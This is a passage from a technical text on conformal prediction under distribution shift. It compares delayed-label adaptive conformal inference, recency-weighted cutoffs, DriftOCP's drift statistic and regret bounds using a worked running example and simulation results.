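The method assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched labels as an open problem. The delay does more than postpone the recovery. Take the operator who issues 200 predictions a day and gets each label 30 days late, and suppose that they apply the update with γ = 0.005 as the labels come in:

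- For 30 days after the shift nothing happens, and coverage is 72.7%.
- When post-shift labels start to arrive, the error level falls below 0 within a day, and every new interval is infinite.
- The labels that arrive over the next 30 days still belong to old predictions with too many misses, so the level keeps falling, to about −5.
- Hits from the infinite intervals then raise it by 0.0005 each, so it takes another 50 days or so to get back to 0.
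- Another month of such hits is still on its way. They push the level above 1, and the sets become empty.

The proof fails at its first step, because a set that contains every possible label no longer guarantees that the next label to arrive is covered.

An operator who has stored the scores can avoid these swings by checking each late label against the current cutoff instead of the one in use when the prediction was made. This makes the update stable again, but the guarantee then applies to the sets the current cutoff would have produced, not the sets users received.

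If labels are prompt but rare, the method still works but takes longer. With one label for every 20 predictions, the 17 excess misses become about 350.

### Weights that favour recent labels

The operator can also recompute the cutoff after every label, giving recent scores more weight. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weighted cutoff as the covariate-shift method, but the operator fixes the weights in advance. A natural choice is ρ for the latest score, ρ² for the one before it, and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. The new point has weight 1.

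Fixed weights need no density ratio, and they don't depend on what kind of shift occurs. If the data are exchangeable, coverage is still at least 90%. Weights based on an estimated density ratio don't guarantee this.

If the data aren't exchangeable, Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage. For each old point i, imagine swapping it with the new point, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the whole sequence of scores before and after the swap. Then

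loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The harm an old point can do is limited by its weight and by how noticeable the swap would be. For independent data, dᵢ is at most 2D − D², where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two scores. In the running example, D is 0.194 for scores from before the shift, so dᵢ is at most 0.35 for those scores, and dᵢ is zero for scores from after the shift.

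After k new labels, the old scores hold a share ρᵏ⁺¹ of the total weight, so the loss is at most 0.35 × ρᵏ⁺¹. For ρ = 0.99 and a long quiet period before the shift:

| Labels since the shift | Weight on old scores | Largest loss under the theorem | Approximate actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 34.7 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 36% | 12.7 | 4 |
| 200 | 13% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 5% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

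The weights gradually reduce the influence of old scores, while a fixed window stays contaminated until the last of them leaves. The coverage bound applies to each new prediction, whereas adaptive conformal inference only guarantees average coverage over the long run. However, the operator can't compute this bound without knowing how far the distribution has moved.

Choosing ρ involves the same trade-off as choosing the step size. At ρ = 0.99, the effective sample size is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 199, so the standard deviation of coverage never falls below about 2 points. At ρ = 0.999, that minimum drops to 0.7 points, but a thousand labels after the shift, the old scores still have 37% of the weight. With a 90% target, ρ must be at least 0.9. Below that, the new point alone would have more than a tenth of the weight, and every set would be infinite.

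Barber and colleagues compared ordinary conformal prediction with their weighted version on records of electricity use in Australia. The ordinary method's coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to it.

### DriftOCP's drift statistic

DriftOCP, the method from Liang and colleagues that recalibrates in ever longer rounds and starts again after each alarm, combines continuous adjustment with detection.

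The method computes a drift statistic for every stretch of consecutive labels that begins within the current round and ends at the latest label. It first finds the block coverage error, which is the number of hits in the stretch minus 90% of the stretch's length. It then divides this error by the square root of the length, because chance fluctuations in the error grow at that rate.

Checking every starting point matters if coverage moves both above and below the target. Suppose the target is 90%, and coverage is 80% for 100 labels and then 100% for the next 100. The expected error over all 200 labels is zero, but the last 100 contain ten hits too many.

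### Regret under sudden and gradual change

Unlike long-run average coverage, regret can distinguish a good predictor from the one that returns everything or nothing, because it counts the gap at each prediction separately. A set that contains everything has a gap of 10 points and an empty set has a gap of 90, so the everything-or-nothing predictor accumulates a regret of 180 over 1,000 predictions. This is slightly worse than the regret of 173 from keeping the old cutoff in the running example. Low regret also implies that average coverage is close to the target, but the reverse isn't true.

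DriftOCP's regret bound, of order √((N + 1)T) for N sudden changes in T predictions, grows with N because the predictor has to relearn the cutoff after each change. Relearning it adds a regret of about 15 over 1,000 predictions but only about 48 over 10,000, because the later predictions benefit from the earlier labels. Nine evenly spaced changes split the 10,000 predictions into ten stretches with a regret of about 15 each, for a total of about 150.

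For gradual change, the order is √T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where K is the sum of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances between each score distribution and the next. The second term comes from choosing how many recent labels to calibrate on. Using the last w labels gives a sampling error of about 1/√w, while the distribution moves by about wK/T over those labels. The two are equal when w is (T/K)^(2/3), which makes the error per prediction about (K/T)^(1/3), or K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) over T predictions.

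Suppose the standard deviation in the running example rises from 1 to 1.5 gradually over 10,000 predictions instead of all at once. K is then about 0.2, the best window is around 1,400 labels, and K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) is about 270. The corresponding figure for one sudden change, √((N + 1)T), is 141. Both figures leave out constants, so the comparison is rough. Slow drift is hard because no large set of labels comes from a single distribution.

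### Why every method loses something after a change

Apart from logarithmic factors, both rates are the best possible in the worst case for methods that choose a cutoff from past scores. For sudden changes, Liang and colleagues prove this with a stream of blocks:

1. Before each block, toss a coin. Depending on the result, the scores in the block follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 or with rate 1 + ε.
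2. The correct cutoffs for a 90% target are 2.303 and 2.303/(1 + ε). For blocks of 100 labels, take ε = 0.05, which makes the second cutoff 2.193.
3. The two distributions are so similar that even with 100 labels from the block, any rule for guessing the coin is wrong at least 3/8 of the time.
4. A cutoff also amounts to a guess, depending on which side of the midpoint 2.248 it falls. If the guess is wrong, coverage is off by at least 0.56 percentage points.
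5. The average coverage error is therefore at least 0.2 points for every prediction in the block.

Longer blocks allow a smaller ε, so the error per prediction scales as one over the square root of the block length, and the total error over a block scales as the square root of its length. Summing over N + 1 blocks of equal length gives a total error of order √((N + 1)T).

The proof holds even if every method knows exactly when each block begins. Labels from earlier blocks contain no information about the new coin toss, so the predictor has to learn its outcome from labels that arrive after the change. This is a worst-case result, and an operator who knows that shifts always lead to one of a few familiar distributions can recognise the new one and reuse an old cutoff, which may take far fewer labels.

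Low regret can also be uninformative when the prediction sets can take any shape. Liang and colleagues note that for labels between 0 and 1, one can cut the range into many thin slices and keep the lower 90% of each. The resulting set covers close to 90% of labels for any reasonably smooth distribution, without using any data. They exclude such sets by limiting the number of intervals in a set. Using a single interval f(x) ± q already excludes them.

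### DriftOCP in simulation

Liang and colleagues tested DriftOCP on simulated streams of 10,000 observations, with a random forest trained on 500 earlier ones and a 90% target. They compared it with a version of adaptive conformal inference that updates the cutoff directly, raising it by 0.9η after a miss and lowering it by 0.1η after a hit. They tried constant step sizes η of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and two that shrink over time. There were four kinds of stream:

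- The noise's standard deviation jumps from 0.5 to 2 at observation 4,000 and to 3.5 at observation 7,000.
- The labels drift upwards by 0.002 per observation, ending 20 units higher.
- The standard deviation grows smoothly from 1 to 9.
- Nothing changes.

The best step size for the adaptive method differed between streams. Large steps tracked the changes but gave erratic cutoffs and high regret when the distribution was stable. Small or shrinking steps lagged, most visibly after the jumps. DriftOCP's regret was consistently low, comparable to the adaptive method's with the best step size for each stream.

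The telescoping argument shows how much coverage a poor choice of η can lose. In the second stream, the cutoff has to rise by about 20. At η = 0.01, that takes 2,000 excess misses, so average coverage over the stream is only about 70%. At η = 0.1, it is 88%. The rule's long-run guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires scores to stay within a fixed range.

DriftOCP also has a setting to choose, its alarm level. Liang and colleagues used a fixed level of 4 instead of the much higher one in their theorem, so the proven regret bound doesn't strictly cover these experiments. In the running example, the expected statistic would reach 4 after about 540 labels, compared with about 125 for the Simple Jumper's CUSUM. Twenty misses in a row would be just enough to reach 4, so a false alarm is practically impossible, and an operator could probably use a lower level.

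A second set of simulations tested whether the model should be updated too. The inputs shifted after observations 3,333 and 6,667, while the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same. In one case, the inputs' standard deviation rose from 1 to 5 and then to 10. A regression fitted once, on 100 observations, gave wider intervals and less stable coverage than one updated after every label. Small errors in a model's coefficients cause prediction errors ten times as large when the inputs are ten times as large, and recalibration can only widen the intervals to allow for them. The version of DriftOCP for updated models has a similar regret bound, but it requires a stable learning method, in which replacing one of m training examples changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by m.

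### Continuous or alarm-driven repair

The next table shows the methods applied to the running example when every label arrives at once. The figures are approximate, and the last row is the provisional cutoff from the plan in the previous section.

| Method | Labels until coverage is about 88% | Excess misses | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.005 | 200 | 17 | Long-run average, any data |
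| Recency weights, ρ = 0.99 | 160 | 13 | Each prediction, minus an unknown loss |
| DriftOCP, alarm level 4 | 660 | 100 | Total regret, independent data, much higher alarm level |
| Alarm, then 50 new labels | 175 | 30 | Conformal coverage if the new labels are exchangeable with later data |

The first two methods do better than waiting for an alarm, especially when the shift is mild. If the standard deviation rises only to 1.1, even a detector given both distributions allows about 33 excess misses at an alarm level of 10,000. Adaptive conformal inference corrects its error level after only about six excess misses.

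This speed makes coverage less accurate when the distribution is stable. With γ = 0.005, coverage is off by 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 for a fixed cutoff based on 1,000 calibration scores. An operator who waits for an alarm can also keep calibrating afterward until the new cutoff is as precise as the old one, whereas with a constant step size or a constant ρ the cutoff never becomes more precise. Users may also find the sets harder to interpret than sets from one fixed cutoff, because their width keeps changing.

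Continuous adjustment can also conceal the shift. Once the rule has widened the sets, the coverage record looks normal again, and a monitor based on hits and misses may never raise an alarm. The model could keep getting worse while coverage stays at 90%, with wider sets as the only sign. This is a serious drawback if the cause is something that someone ought to fix, such as a broken sensor or a change in how people record the labels. DriftOCP at least records when it resets.

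The operator can also run a conformal test martingale on the scores while adaptive conformal inference adjusts the sets. The martingale works just as well this way because the scores don't depend on the cutoff, as long as the predictions don't influence the labels. The adaptive rule then limits the loss of coverage between the shift and the alarm, and labels from after the alarm can still provide a clean calibration set. It also helps to plot the working error level. If it falls from 0.10 to 0.014, the predictor now needs a cutoff that only one in 70 of its original scores exceeded.
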